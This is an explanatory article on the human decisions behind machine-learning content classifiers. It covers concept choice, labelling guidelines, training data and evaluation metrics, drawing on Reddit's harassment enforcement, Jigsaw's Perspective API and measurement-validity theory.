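# Human choices in machine-learning content classifiers: the concept, the labelling guidelines, the metric and the training data

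## How a content classifier is built and where people decide

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a piece of content, such as a post, an image or a passage of text, to a category such as harassment, nudity or spam. It usually gives the item a score, which software compares with a cut-off. Social media platforms run classifiers to find posts that break their rules. Developers of AI systems use them as well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that use a fixed list of harms to classify people's prompts to an AI system and the system's outputs. Developers also use classifiers to score web pages and select which ones to keep for training a new language model.

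Platforms automated some moderation before they had classifiers. Keyword filters catch listed words, and hashing turns an image or video into a short string of characters so a platform can recognise a file it has already identified. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) dates YouTube's copyright-matching system to 2007 and PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for detecting child sexual abuse images, to 2009. These tools find copies and near-copies, whereas a classifier learns statistical patterns from examples and can score a post that nobody has seen before. Google announced in 2017 that it would train classifiers to find terrorist and violent extremist content, and other uses followed within a few years.

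People make four decisions when they turn a written rule into a running classifier. They choose the concept, which is the idea the classifier should detect. They write the labelling guidelines, which tell labellers how to recognise that concept. They assemble the training data, the labelled examples the model learns from. And they pick a top-line metric, the one or few numbers the team uses to judge whether the classifier has improved.

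### From a policy to a concept

Suppose a discussion site adopts Reddit's rule against harassment and wants a classifier to help enforce it. Reddit's report for the last quarter of 2023, submitted under a California law, defines harassment as "anything that works to shut someone out of the conversation through intimidation or abuse". This includes menacing someone, directing abuse at a person or group, following them around the site, or otherwise behaving in a way that would discourage a reasonable person from taking part. Annoying people, downvoting them and strongly disagreeing with them do not count.

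This is the policy, and the team still has to decide how much of it the classifier should capture. Following someone from forum to forum is harassment under the rule, yet no single comment reveals it. If the classifier receives one comment at a time, the team has in effect narrowed the concept to abusive wording. The team also needs a proxy, something observable that stands in for the concept: user reports, moderators' removals, or the answers of labellers who read the posts. Together, the definition and the proxy make up the concept approximation. (Measurement theorists use the term construct validity for how well such a measure captures what it is meant to capture.)

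Reddit's history shows how changing the concept changes what a classifier should flag. Until 2019 the company could act only on behaviour that was "continued" or "systematic", and it required that users fear for their safety in the real world. It later called this bar "an incorrect calibration" in a statement carried by Social Media Today. A classifier that followed the old definition would leave up a single vicious message from a stranger, while one that followed the new definition should flag it. The proxy changed at the same time. Digital Trends reported that only the victim could report abuse under the old rules, so a team that used user reports as labels would have had none from bystanders.

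### Writing the labelling guidelines

A labeller, whether a person or a model, needs more than a one-paragraph definition. Published policies are long: Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social media platform, and about 26,000 in Meta's, which consists mostly of detailed enforcement rules. Guidelines turn such material into instructions for a particular labelling job. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for content labelling, uses a standard format: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and examples of borderline cases. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators traditionally tested draft guidelines on invented scenarios and edge cases and reported what was unclear.

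Edge cases for the harassment rule are easy to find. Two friends trade insults in a gaming forum. A user quotes a threat she has received and asks what to do about it. Someone affectionately uses a slur for a group he belongs to. If the guidelines tell labellers to go by the wording alone, the finished classifier will tend to flag all three posts. If they tell labellers to allow for context, it will tend to leave these posts up, but will probably also miss some real abuse that looks like banter.

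TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, points out that text about hate speech shares many words with hate speech and is harder to classify. People in the targeted groups are more likely to write about hate speech, so classification errors can affect them more than other users.

Guidelines also determine whether labellers agree. *CoPE* restricts its training method to policies on which human raters had an agreement score of at least 0.9 out of 1, and concedes that highly subjective categories may not reach that score.

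### Assembling the training data

The site now needs posts to label, but harmful posts have a low base rate, which is the share of all items that belong to the category. When Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 Bluesky posts at random and labelled them by hand, they judged 2.7% unsafe, counting all kinds of harm together. A random sample of that size would give the harassment team 27 examples at most, and probably far fewer. The same researchers also drew 1,000 unmoderated posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had already moderated, and judged 34.6% of those unsafe. Searching for posts similar to known violations therefore yields many more examples for the same amount of labelling, but the resulting collection resembles what the platform was already finding.

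The next step is labelling. According to TSPA, trained moderators give the most reliable labels because they know the policy best, but some organisations use contractors or crowdsourcing platforms instead. User reports cost less but are less accurate, and people have filed false ones to harass others. Where labels are doubtful, a team can collect several per post and take a vote. Majumdar and colleagues had two people label every post independently and a third settle disagreements. Agreement between labellers was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

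A platform with years of moderation behind it can skip much of this work and reuse old decisions. Reddit did so for the harassment filter it offered its volunteer moderators in 2024. The company's support page, quoted by Android Authority, described a model trained on moderator actions and on content removed by Reddit's internal tools and enforcement teams. Those records are plentiful, but they are a different proxy for harassment. Reddit's moderators enforce their own communities' rules as well as the sitewide policy, so a removal need not mean harassment unless the developer separates the two kinds of removal. A model trained on removals by automated tools can also take over those tools' mistakes and become more confident in them, which TSPA calls reinforcement.

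The same concept and guidelines would produce a different classifier if the training data were different. If nearly all the labelled posts are in English, users who write in Portuguese will probably see more abuse left up and more harmless posts taken down. If the examples come mostly from political forums, the classifier may do badly on insults in football forums.

### Training, testing and the choice of metric

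The team sets some labelled posts aside for testing and trains the model on the rest. The model scores a post, and software compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to bring its score for that post a little closer to the label. After many repetitions, the model can score new posts, typically from 0 to 1. A higher score means that a post looks more like the examples labelled as harassment. Among posts that score 0.9, the share that labellers would call harassment may be well above or below 90%, so the score is not automatically a probability.

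To turn scores into decisions the team sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts on an item. Two kinds of error are then possible. A false positive is a harmless post that the system flags, and a false negative is a violating post that it misses. Take a site with 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are harassment according to the labels:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
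| Violating | 8,000 (caught) | 2,000 (false negatives) | 10,000 |
| Not violating | 9,900 (false positives) | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is 10,000 out of 1,000,000, or 1%. Recall, the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, is 8,000 / 10,000, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that violate the rule, is 8,000 / 17,900, or about 45%. More than half of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the classifier flags only 1% of harmless posts (9,900 out of 990,000), because harmless posts outnumber harassing ones 99 to 1.

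This result depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are harassment. With the same 80% recall and 1% error on harmless posts, the classifier's precision would rise to about 90% on a site where a tenth of posts are harassment and fall to about 7% on a site where one in a thousand is. Precision measured on a test set with a larger share of violations than the site will therefore be higher than the precision users experience.

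Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less informative here. It is 98.8% in the table, but software that flagged nothing would reach 99%. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean accuracy, precision or recall.

The team has to decide which of these numbers to judge new versions by. Suppose a new version catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harassing posts but wrongly flags 20,000 harmless ones. Recall has risen to 90% and precision has dropped to 31%. The team keeps the old version if its top-line metric is precision, but releases the new one if it is recall, in which case users see less harassment and lose more harmless posts. Bluesky's deployed system flags posts very cautiously. On the random sample, Majumdar and colleagues measured precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.12, so all its flags were correct, but it caught only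 about one unsafe post in eight. Both figures are rough because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts.

### Threshold, action and appeal

People can change the threshold without retraining the classifier. Raising it reduces the number of flags and usually increases precision, while recall either stays the same or falls. Kayyali recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced such a change in January 2025, when he said the company would require much higher confidence before its filters took content down.

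A system can also have several thresholds. In TSPA's example, the system automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends posts between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. Reddit says it similarly removes content automatically when confidence is high and uses human review otherwise. Reddit may also warn the author, suspend them for three or seven days, or ban them permanently, depending on the severity of the violation and their record.

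In the last quarter of 2023, Reddit's users, moderators, staff and automated systems flagged about 7.1 million items as possible harassment. Automated systems alone flagged 6.0 million of these. Reddit removed about 535,000 items for harassment. Dividing removals by flags would not give precision, because the flagged total includes chat messages, which the removal count leaves out, and volunteer moderators took down many of the flagged items themselves.

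Users can appeal if they think the site made a mistake. Reddit received 18,307 appeals against account sanctions for harassment in that quarter and reversed the sanction in 2,807 cases, or 15%. Successful appeals provide useful corrected labels for the next round of training, but these corrections cover only false positives that users chose to appeal. They miss harassing posts that stayed up, because the people who wrote them have no reason to appeal.

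### Classifiers that take the policy in words

The classifiers described so far learn a category from labelled examples. Since large language models became widely available, developers have also been able to give a general-purpose model the written policy and a post, and ask whether the post violates the policy. Palla and colleagues call this "policy-as-prompt". *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formalises the method with a prompt *q* that combines a task instruction, the policy and the content. The model returns the probability of a violation given *q*, and software compares that probability with a threshold τ. The team sets τ using validation posts, to meet its targets for precision and recall or to reflect how serious each kind of error is.

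The difference matters in practice when the policy changes. If the site decides that one-off insults no longer count as harassment, the owners of a trained classifier must relabel old posts, which Palla and colleagues call "often impractical", or collect new ones, and then retrain, whereas the owners of an instructed classifier edit its written instructions. Separate studies test how reliably language models apply such instructions.

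In the instructed version, people still choose the concept and the metric, but the guidelines become part of the prompt. The team no longer needs thousands of labelled posts to teach the model this rule. It still needs some to check whether the model applies the rule as intended, and it may put a few in the prompt as worked examples. The model's earlier training, which the site usually cannot influence, also affects the result.

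Systems of either type can contain a language model. Reddit's 2024 harassment filter runs on one, but it is a trained classifier because it learned its category from past removals. Rules Hub, which Reddit announced in August 2026, works from instructions. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), moderators write a community rule in plain language and a language model assesses whether posts and comments match the rule's intent. Android Authority (2026) reports that moderators who trust the model can let it remove posts without a human check, though Reddit does not yet consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in its larger or more complicated communities.

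## Choosing the concept: what measurement theory says about labels and proxies

Nobody can directly observe whether a post is harassment. Labellers read it and form a judgement, which the team records as if it were a property of the post. Social scientists face the same difficulty with intelligence, political ideology and social class, and they use measurement theory to address it. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) proposed that computer scientists do the same. They use "construct" for an unobservable idea, such as the concept behind a classifier, and "operationalisation" for the way a researcher makes it measurable.

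One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. A researcher might use income as a proxy for it. An artist with a fortune and a small income would get a low score, even though her status is high. Even if the researcher recorded her income perfectly, the score would be wrong because the researcher assumed that income and status are the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness result from such mismatches, and that computer scientists miss them because they treat the proxy as the construct itself.

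In machine learning, the proxy becomes the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, uses toxicity as an example. Toxicity is the construct, and any procedure for labelling text as toxic is a way of measuring it, even if the practitioner doesn't see it that way. Some target variables involve bigger assumptions than others. The closing value of a stock index is fairly robust. Loan default is less clear than it sounds, since in one Federal Reserve dataset it covers people who were 90 days late on any account, as well as those with a new collection agency account. Crime is worse, because the records show only arrests and convictions, which depend on whom the police watch. Harassment labels taken from user reports or past removals have a similar weakness, since they record only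 what somebody noticed and acted on.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "toxic". The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to observable things. The instruments are the guidelines, labellers and classifiers, and the measurements are the labels and scores they produce. These levels separate the conceptual question of whether the definition captures what people care about from the operational question of whether the labels follow the definition. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning developers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments, which leaves the definition implicit in guidelines and code that outsiders find hard to examine.

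Their example is text that demeans social groups. A team could list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and count how often each one occurs. People from those groups could criticise the list without knowing any machine learning, for instance by pointing out that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for such lists, the "concept spec", in which each pattern has slots that take a set of values. It also proposes a worksheet for checking the spec before anyone builds an instrument from it.

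### Jigsaw's definition of toxicity

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scores text for toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. According to Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page, the service will close after 31 December 2026.

Jigsaw chose the term "toxicity" over "abuse" and "hate speech", and defines it as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". The definition combines a manner of speaking with its likely effect. It suits a newspaper that wants readers to keep talking in its comment section, but it covers different posts from a definition of hate speech.

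*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes hate speech by a clear link between the abuse and the target's membership of a group. "They should lock you up!" is threatening, but under this definition it is not hate speech, even if the target belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech. The table applies both definitions to four invented posts.

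| Post | Toxic by Jigsaw's definition? | Hate speech by a group-based definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A reader calls another reader's argument idiotic | Probably | No, because the insult has nothing to do with a group |
| A user tells a stranger that someone should lock him up | Probably | No, for the same reason |
| A courteous post argues that employers should not hire people of a certain ethnicity | Doubtful, because the tone is polite, though people of that ethnicity may well leave | Yes, if the definition covers incitement to discrimination |
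| A user tells a racist joke in a forum whose members all enjoy such jokes | Doubtful, because few members would leave | Yes, if the definition covers insults to a group |

A platform that used a toxicity score to enforce a hate speech rule would therefore tend to remove ordinary rudeness and leave up some politely worded bigotry. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same substitution in research, where studies of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models measure toxicity without mentioning the difference.

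The labels also differ from the published definition. Jigsaw's labels came from raters who read comments, so they record guesses about whether others would leave, not actual departures. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) illustrates the scoring with a comment that 6 out of 10 raters call toxic, which gets 0.6. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the labelling scheme let raters call a comment toxic for either reason alone. Raters could therefore label the courteous post in the third row toxic because it would drive people away.

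### Building a definition from separate criteria

Khurana and colleagues do not offer a single correct definition of hate speech. They set out five decisions that a team should make, or deliberately leave open, depending on what the classifier is for:

1. Which groups count as targets? A system that supports Belgian law would include groups defined by language, while a Dutch one would not.
2. Does abuse of a socially dominant group count? A team can include it, exclude it, or include only the worst cases, such as calls for violence.
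3. Does it matter who is speaking? A team might exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group, or treat a chief executive's remarks about female engineers more strictly than an ordinary user's.
4. What connects the abuse to the group? The text must contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. This is the only criterion that Khurana and colleagues treat as compulsory.
5. What might the post lead to? Most definitions cover incitement to hatred or violence, and some add discrimination or insult.

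Two "hate speech" classifiers can define hate speech differently. A platform may want a broad definition to keep its users comfortable, while a prosecutor needs a narrow one that covers only punishable speech.

Khurana and colleagues used the criteria to compare the definitions behind 20 English datasets. Eighteen specified target groups, but only six specified what kind of reference to the group a post had to contain, and none mentioned the speaker. A developer who downloads one of the other 14 cannot tell from its definition whether "hate speech" includes a reclaimed slur. Even with the criteria, a team has to decide how severe a post must be to count, since "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both incite violence.

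### Testing what a toxicity classifier measures

Measurement theorists distinguish reliability from validity. A reliable classifier gives the same post the same score each time, as long as the concept has not changed. Perspective had poor reliability because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which a later version reclassified about 10,000 prompts in one benchmark from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

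A perfectly reliable classifier can still measure the wrong thing, in which case it lacks construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which a team assesses by collecting several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues add that the team must collect this evidence again whenever it uses the classifier in a new setting. Comparing the classifier's output with a labelled test set provides only one narrow kind of evidence.

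Content validity means that the measurement covers all of the concept and nothing else. To test it, a team could list the forms that toxicity takes, ask people who receive such comments what the list is missing, and check whether the classifier has enough information to recognise each form. Perspective scored short texts without the surrounding conversation. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that labellers judged a larger share of samples toxic when they had context.

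A team can test convergent validity by comparing a classifier's scores with another measurement of the same concept, such as the opinions of a fresh panel of readers. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be toxic. The second measurement has to be sound as well. Detoxify, an open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published, so agreement between the two may only reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

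The opposite check is discriminant validity. Scores should not correlate with things unrelated to the concept, and should correlate with related things only as much as those things are related to it. To test this, the team could write harmless sentences that differ only in the identity they mention and see whether the scores change. Jigsaw's own early evaluations found that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The team could also compare toxicity scores with a count of swear words. Some correlation is expected, but if the two matched almost perfectly, the classifier would be detecting little more than profanity.

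Predictive validity is the extent to which scores predict something outside the measurement that should be related to the concept. Jigsaw's definition suggests testing whether people leave a discussion more often after a high-scoring comment than after a low-scoring one in the same forum. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence against a general effect of this kind. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic content from their feeds, and an observational study found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees. This evidence does not quite test the definition, since a comment can attract many replies and still drive its target away. It does suggest that the effect depends on the reader, whereas Perspective gives each comment a single score for everyone. If a test like this fails, the fault may lie in the definition or in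 the classifier. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a second instrument built on the same definition to help tell which.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. Before launch, a team could run the classifier on a sample of real posts, have people review the flags, and compare how many harmless posts each group of users would lose. Developers also used Perspective to filter training text for language models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that because Perspective flagged African-American English and LGBTQ content too often, filtering removed a disproportionate amount of both and left the models worse at understanding these communities. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measurement in a setting where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

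### How the gaps add up

The distance between a classifier and the concept has three parts. The model may disagree with the labels, the labels may disagree with a correct reading of the guidelines, and the guidelines may disagree with the concept. Suppose a team tests its harassment classifier on 1,000 posts, about half of them harassing:

| Gap | Example of a cause | Posts affected |
|---|---|---|
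| Model and labels | The model has seen too few examples of sarcasm | 50 (5%) |
| Labels and guidelines | Labellers overlook an exception for quoted threats | 80 (8%) |
| Guidelines and concept | The guidelines ignore repeated unwanted contact | 100 (10%) |

The team reports 95% accuracy, because it has compared the model only with the labels. If the three gaps affect different posts, the classifier is wrong about 230 of them, or 23%. With *M* for the model's decision, *L* for the label, *G* for the correct reading of the guidelines and *C* for the concept, the rule is:

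P(*M* ≠ *C*) ≤ P(*M* ≠ *L*) + P(*L* ≠ *G*) + P(*G* ≠ *C*) = 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.23

The true figure can be lower because two mistakes on the same post cancel out when there are only two possible answers. If the three kinds of disagreement occurred independently, the classifier would misclassify 19.8% of posts. All the mistakes could cancel, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. The accuracy figure isn't enough to determine where in this range the classifier falls.

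Suppose the team collects ten times as many labels from the same labellers under the same guidelines. The model will imitate the labellers more closely, and test accuracy might rise towards 100%. Up to 180 of the 1,000 posts could still be misclassified, because the other two gaps have not changed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out more generally that more data makes a model better at capturing a flawed target.

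Random slips by labellers are partly an exception, because they give a model no pattern to learn and tend to average out. But the mistakes in this example cannot all be random. The labels are wrong on 80 posts and the model's answers differ from the labels on only 50, so the model must repeat the labellers' mistake on at least 30. More labels of the same kind would reinforce these mistakes.

The other gaps have to be measured differently. The people who wrote the guidelines can relabel a sample to find out how often labellers misapplied them. To estimate the third gap, the team has to compare the labels the guidelines produce with the judgements of people who know what the policy is meant to achieve, or who suffer the harm. High agreement between labellers can't replace this comparison, because labellers who all follow the same bad instruction will still agree. The gaps can also widen as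 developers add automated steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models how losses of validity compound in the automated evaluation of AI agents.

### Health-care costs as a proxy for need

The clearest measured case of a failed proxy comes from medicine. US health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex conditions for programmes that offer extra help. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, these algorithms are based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many use the cost of care as a proxy for need. Costs are convenient because health systems already record them.

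Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined a widely used algorithm of this type. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care was unequal, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

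By some measures of predictive accuracy, cost had looked like an effective proxy for health, but a model can predict costs very well and still rank patients badly by need. In terms of the three gaps, the model was close to labels that were far from the concept. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* says that developers can correct a bias that comes from the data by collecting more data, but they need an audit to find one that comes from an assumption built into the program.

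The researchers could measure the failure because they had information about patients' health that the model did not use. Moderation teams rarely have anything comparable. Suppose members of one community have stopped reporting harassment because nothing came of their reports. The site's records will show little harassment there, and a classifier trained on those records will probably leave more of it up. The team could discover this only with other evidence, such as a survey of the community or a random sample of its posts.

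### When people disagree about the concept

One objection is that toxicity, unlike illness, is not a matter of fact. If people disagree about what toxicity is, nobody can say that the guidelines miss the concept by 10%.

Some traditions in measurement theory accept this and require a single agreed understanding of the concept before anyone can establish that a measure is valid. Jacobs and Wallach follow a tradition that only requires researchers to state which understanding they are measuring. A critic can therefore show that Perspective poorly measures toxicity as Jigsaw defines it without accepting that Jigsaw chose the right concept. Likewise, the 10% in the example is a distance from one chosen understanding, and someone with another understanding would get a different number.

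Measurement theory also helps separate technical disputes from disputes about values. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides had different ideas of fairness, so better calculations could not have resolved the argument. Jacobs and Wallach want such arguments held openly, where the people affected can take part.

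Labelling projects also choose between prescriptive and descriptive labelling, a distinction that Röttger and colleagues described in 2021 and Khurana and colleagues build on. In prescriptive labelling, labellers apply the written criteria whatever they personally think, so disagreement is a sign of a mistake or an unclear rule. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, and disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to know. The gap between labels and guidelines in the table above exists only in prescriptive labelling, because labellers who are giving their own opinions are not applying a rule.

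Khurana and colleagues argue that a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers needs consistent labels and so, ideally, the prescriptive method. They criticise datasets that are descriptive by accident, such as one from 2017 that did not define the possible targets of hate speech. The labellers had to decide for themselves who could count as a target, and a developer who trains a classifier on their labels may mistake the labellers' opinions for a policy.

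Hartmann and colleagues want to preserve disagreement by having toxicity scores reflect how many people agree. They also want developers to document how judgements vary with the labeller's identity and the group under attack. Jigsaw has published some of the data needed for this. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the company released individual raters' labels for a collection of comments, most of which 3 to 10 people had rated. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* shows that such information can be used to set a separate threshold for each person, which improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for thresholds set by demographic group.

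Personal thresholds work when each reader filters their own feed. But when a platform deletes a post, the post disappears for everyone, so someone has to decide whose objections count. If a tenth of the raters belong to the group that a post attacks, and only they find it hateful, a majority vote would record the post as harmless. A score of 0.1 would preserve their objection, but the platform would still have to decide whether that is enough to take the post down.

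## Choosing the metric: formal analysis and re-scoring studies

After a team has chosen a concept and collected labels, it still has to decide which mistakes matter most. When changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, the main metric determines whether the team counts the change as an improvement.

Take the site from the first section, which has 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of them harassing. Call the classifier's original threshold setting A. Setting B is the same classifier with a stricter threshold. Write TP for violating posts that the classifier flags (true positives), TN for harmless posts that it leaves alone (true negatives), FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. The usual metrics are:

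- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

| | Setting A | Setting B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing posts caught (TP) | 8,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Harassing posts missed (FN) | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged (FP) | 9,900 | 990 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
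| Precision | 45% | 83% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0 |

A team that judged by accuracy would rather switch the classifier off than run it at setting A. Wei, Zufall and Jia showed the same problem on real comments in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024), using a deliberately crude filter based on ten keywords. In a collection of about 1.7 million comments, the filter caught only a third of the toxic ones, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%. Since 5.9% of the comments were toxic, removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

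F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It leaves out the harmless posts that the classifier correctly ignored, which is why flagging nothing scores zero. The formula adds wrongly flagged posts (FP) and missed posts (FN) together and compares the total with the number of catches, so choosing by F1 means treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Setting A makes about 1.5 mistakes per catch and setting B about 1.2, so B has the higher F1. Under F2, a variant that gives misses four times the weight of wrongful flags, A scores higher, with 0.69 against 0.54 for B.

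Statisticians have proposed other measures for cases where one class is rare. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) surveys several, including balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless posts not flagged. It is 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. MCC is a correlation between flags and labels that uses all four counts. It is 0.59 for A and 0.64 for B, so MCC favors B while balanced accuracy favors A. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that metrics are not interchangeable and that developers should choose them according to the errors that matter in use.

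The make-up of the test set can also reverse the choice. Suppose the team tests on a collection that is half harassment, and the classifier makes errors at the same rates as before. Precision at setting A is now 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.01), or 98.8%, compared with 45% on the site. F1 rises to 0.88 for A but only to 0.67 for B. A team that picked its threshold by F1 on this test set would choose A, which has the lower F1 on the site.

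Some teams fix one of the two rates in advance. To report precision at fixed recall, they choose a recall *r*, find the highest threshold at which the classifier reaches it, and give the precision there. This classifier's precision is 45% at 80% recall and 83% at 50% recall. This method makes the judgement about errors easier to see, because someone has to decide what share of harassment the site can acceptably miss.

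### Putting a cost on each mistake

A team can also state the judgement outright by assigning a penalty c_FP to each wrongful flag and c_FN to each miss. The total penalty is then c_FP × FP + c_FN × FN. If both penalties are 1, the total is 11,900 for setting A and 5,990 for setting B. If a miss counts *w* times as much as a wrongful flag, the totals are 9,900 + 2,000*w* for A and 990 + 5,000*w* for B, so A has the lower total once *w* is above 2.97. Moving from B to A catches 3,000 more harassing posts but adds 8,910 wrongful flags, so it is worthwhile only if each extra catch justifies about three wrongful flags.

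Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule. It requires calibrated scores, which means that among posts with a score of *p*, a share *p* really are violations. If the site removes such a post, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because removal is a mistake only when the post is harmless. If the site leaves it up, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing, removal is the cheaper option when

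(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN, or *p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a wrongful removal are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25, and the site should remove some posts that are probably harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation* says that, with human reviewers too, it may be worth accepting several false positives for every false negative when someone faces an imminent risk of serious physical harm.

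The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the costs that would justify a given threshold. If a site removes posts only above 0.99 and leaves the rest up, it is acting as if a wrongful removal were 99 times as bad as a miss. If posts below 0.99 instead go to a human reviewer who is always right, and each review costs *c*, automatic removal is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × c_FP < *c*. A threshold of 0.99 then means that a review costs a hundredth as much as a wrongful removal. When Meta demanded more confidence before removing posts in 2025, it in effect raised the cost it assigned to wrongful removals.

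A classification error can do more harm on one post than on another. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. A threat that a million people will see might likewise warrant a lower threshold than one in a forum with five readers, but a site with a single threshold treats both alike.

Scores that are calibrated on one collection can be badly wrong on another, and Elkan gives a correction for this as well. If *b* is the base rate in the original collection and *b*′ the base rate on the site, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

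*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*b*′(1 − *b*)] / [*b*(1 − *b*′)].

Suppose the team calibrated its classifier on posts that were half harassment. On the site, where 1% of posts are harassment, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only about 8%, and a post needs a score of 0.99 to have a 50% chance of being harassment. The correction assumes that harassing and harmless posts each look the same in both places and that only their proportions differ. That assumption will often fail if the team gathered its examples by searching for posts similar to past violations.

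Wei and colleagues connect false positives with freedom of expression and false negatives with the right to non-discrimination, and a team has no common measure for weighing the two. Any threshold it picks will still favour one kind of error over the other, even if it never assigns them explicit weights. Wei and colleagues encourage regulators to look at precision and recall separately, because accuracy or F1 alone wouldn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

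### AUC and its versions for subgroups

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless posts flagged, at every possible threshold. The area has a simple interpretation:

AUC = P(a random violating post scores higher than a random harmless post),

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scores give 0.5. Settings A and B belong to the same classifier, so they have the same AUC, and the metric cannot help the team choose between them. Joining the two settings on the curve with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.90, even though more than half the flags at setting A are wrong. AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers across test sets but uninformative about how many flags will be wrong on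 a particular site.

A good overall AUC can also hide poor ranking for one group. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed three further AUCs to detect this in Jigsaw's toxicity classifiers. They divide the test set into comments that mention an identity, such as "gay" (the subgroup), and all other comments (the background), and compare different parts:

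- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value means that the harmless ones score too high, so users who mention the identity will probably suffer false positives.
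- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value points to false negatives, such as attacks on the group that the classifier misses.

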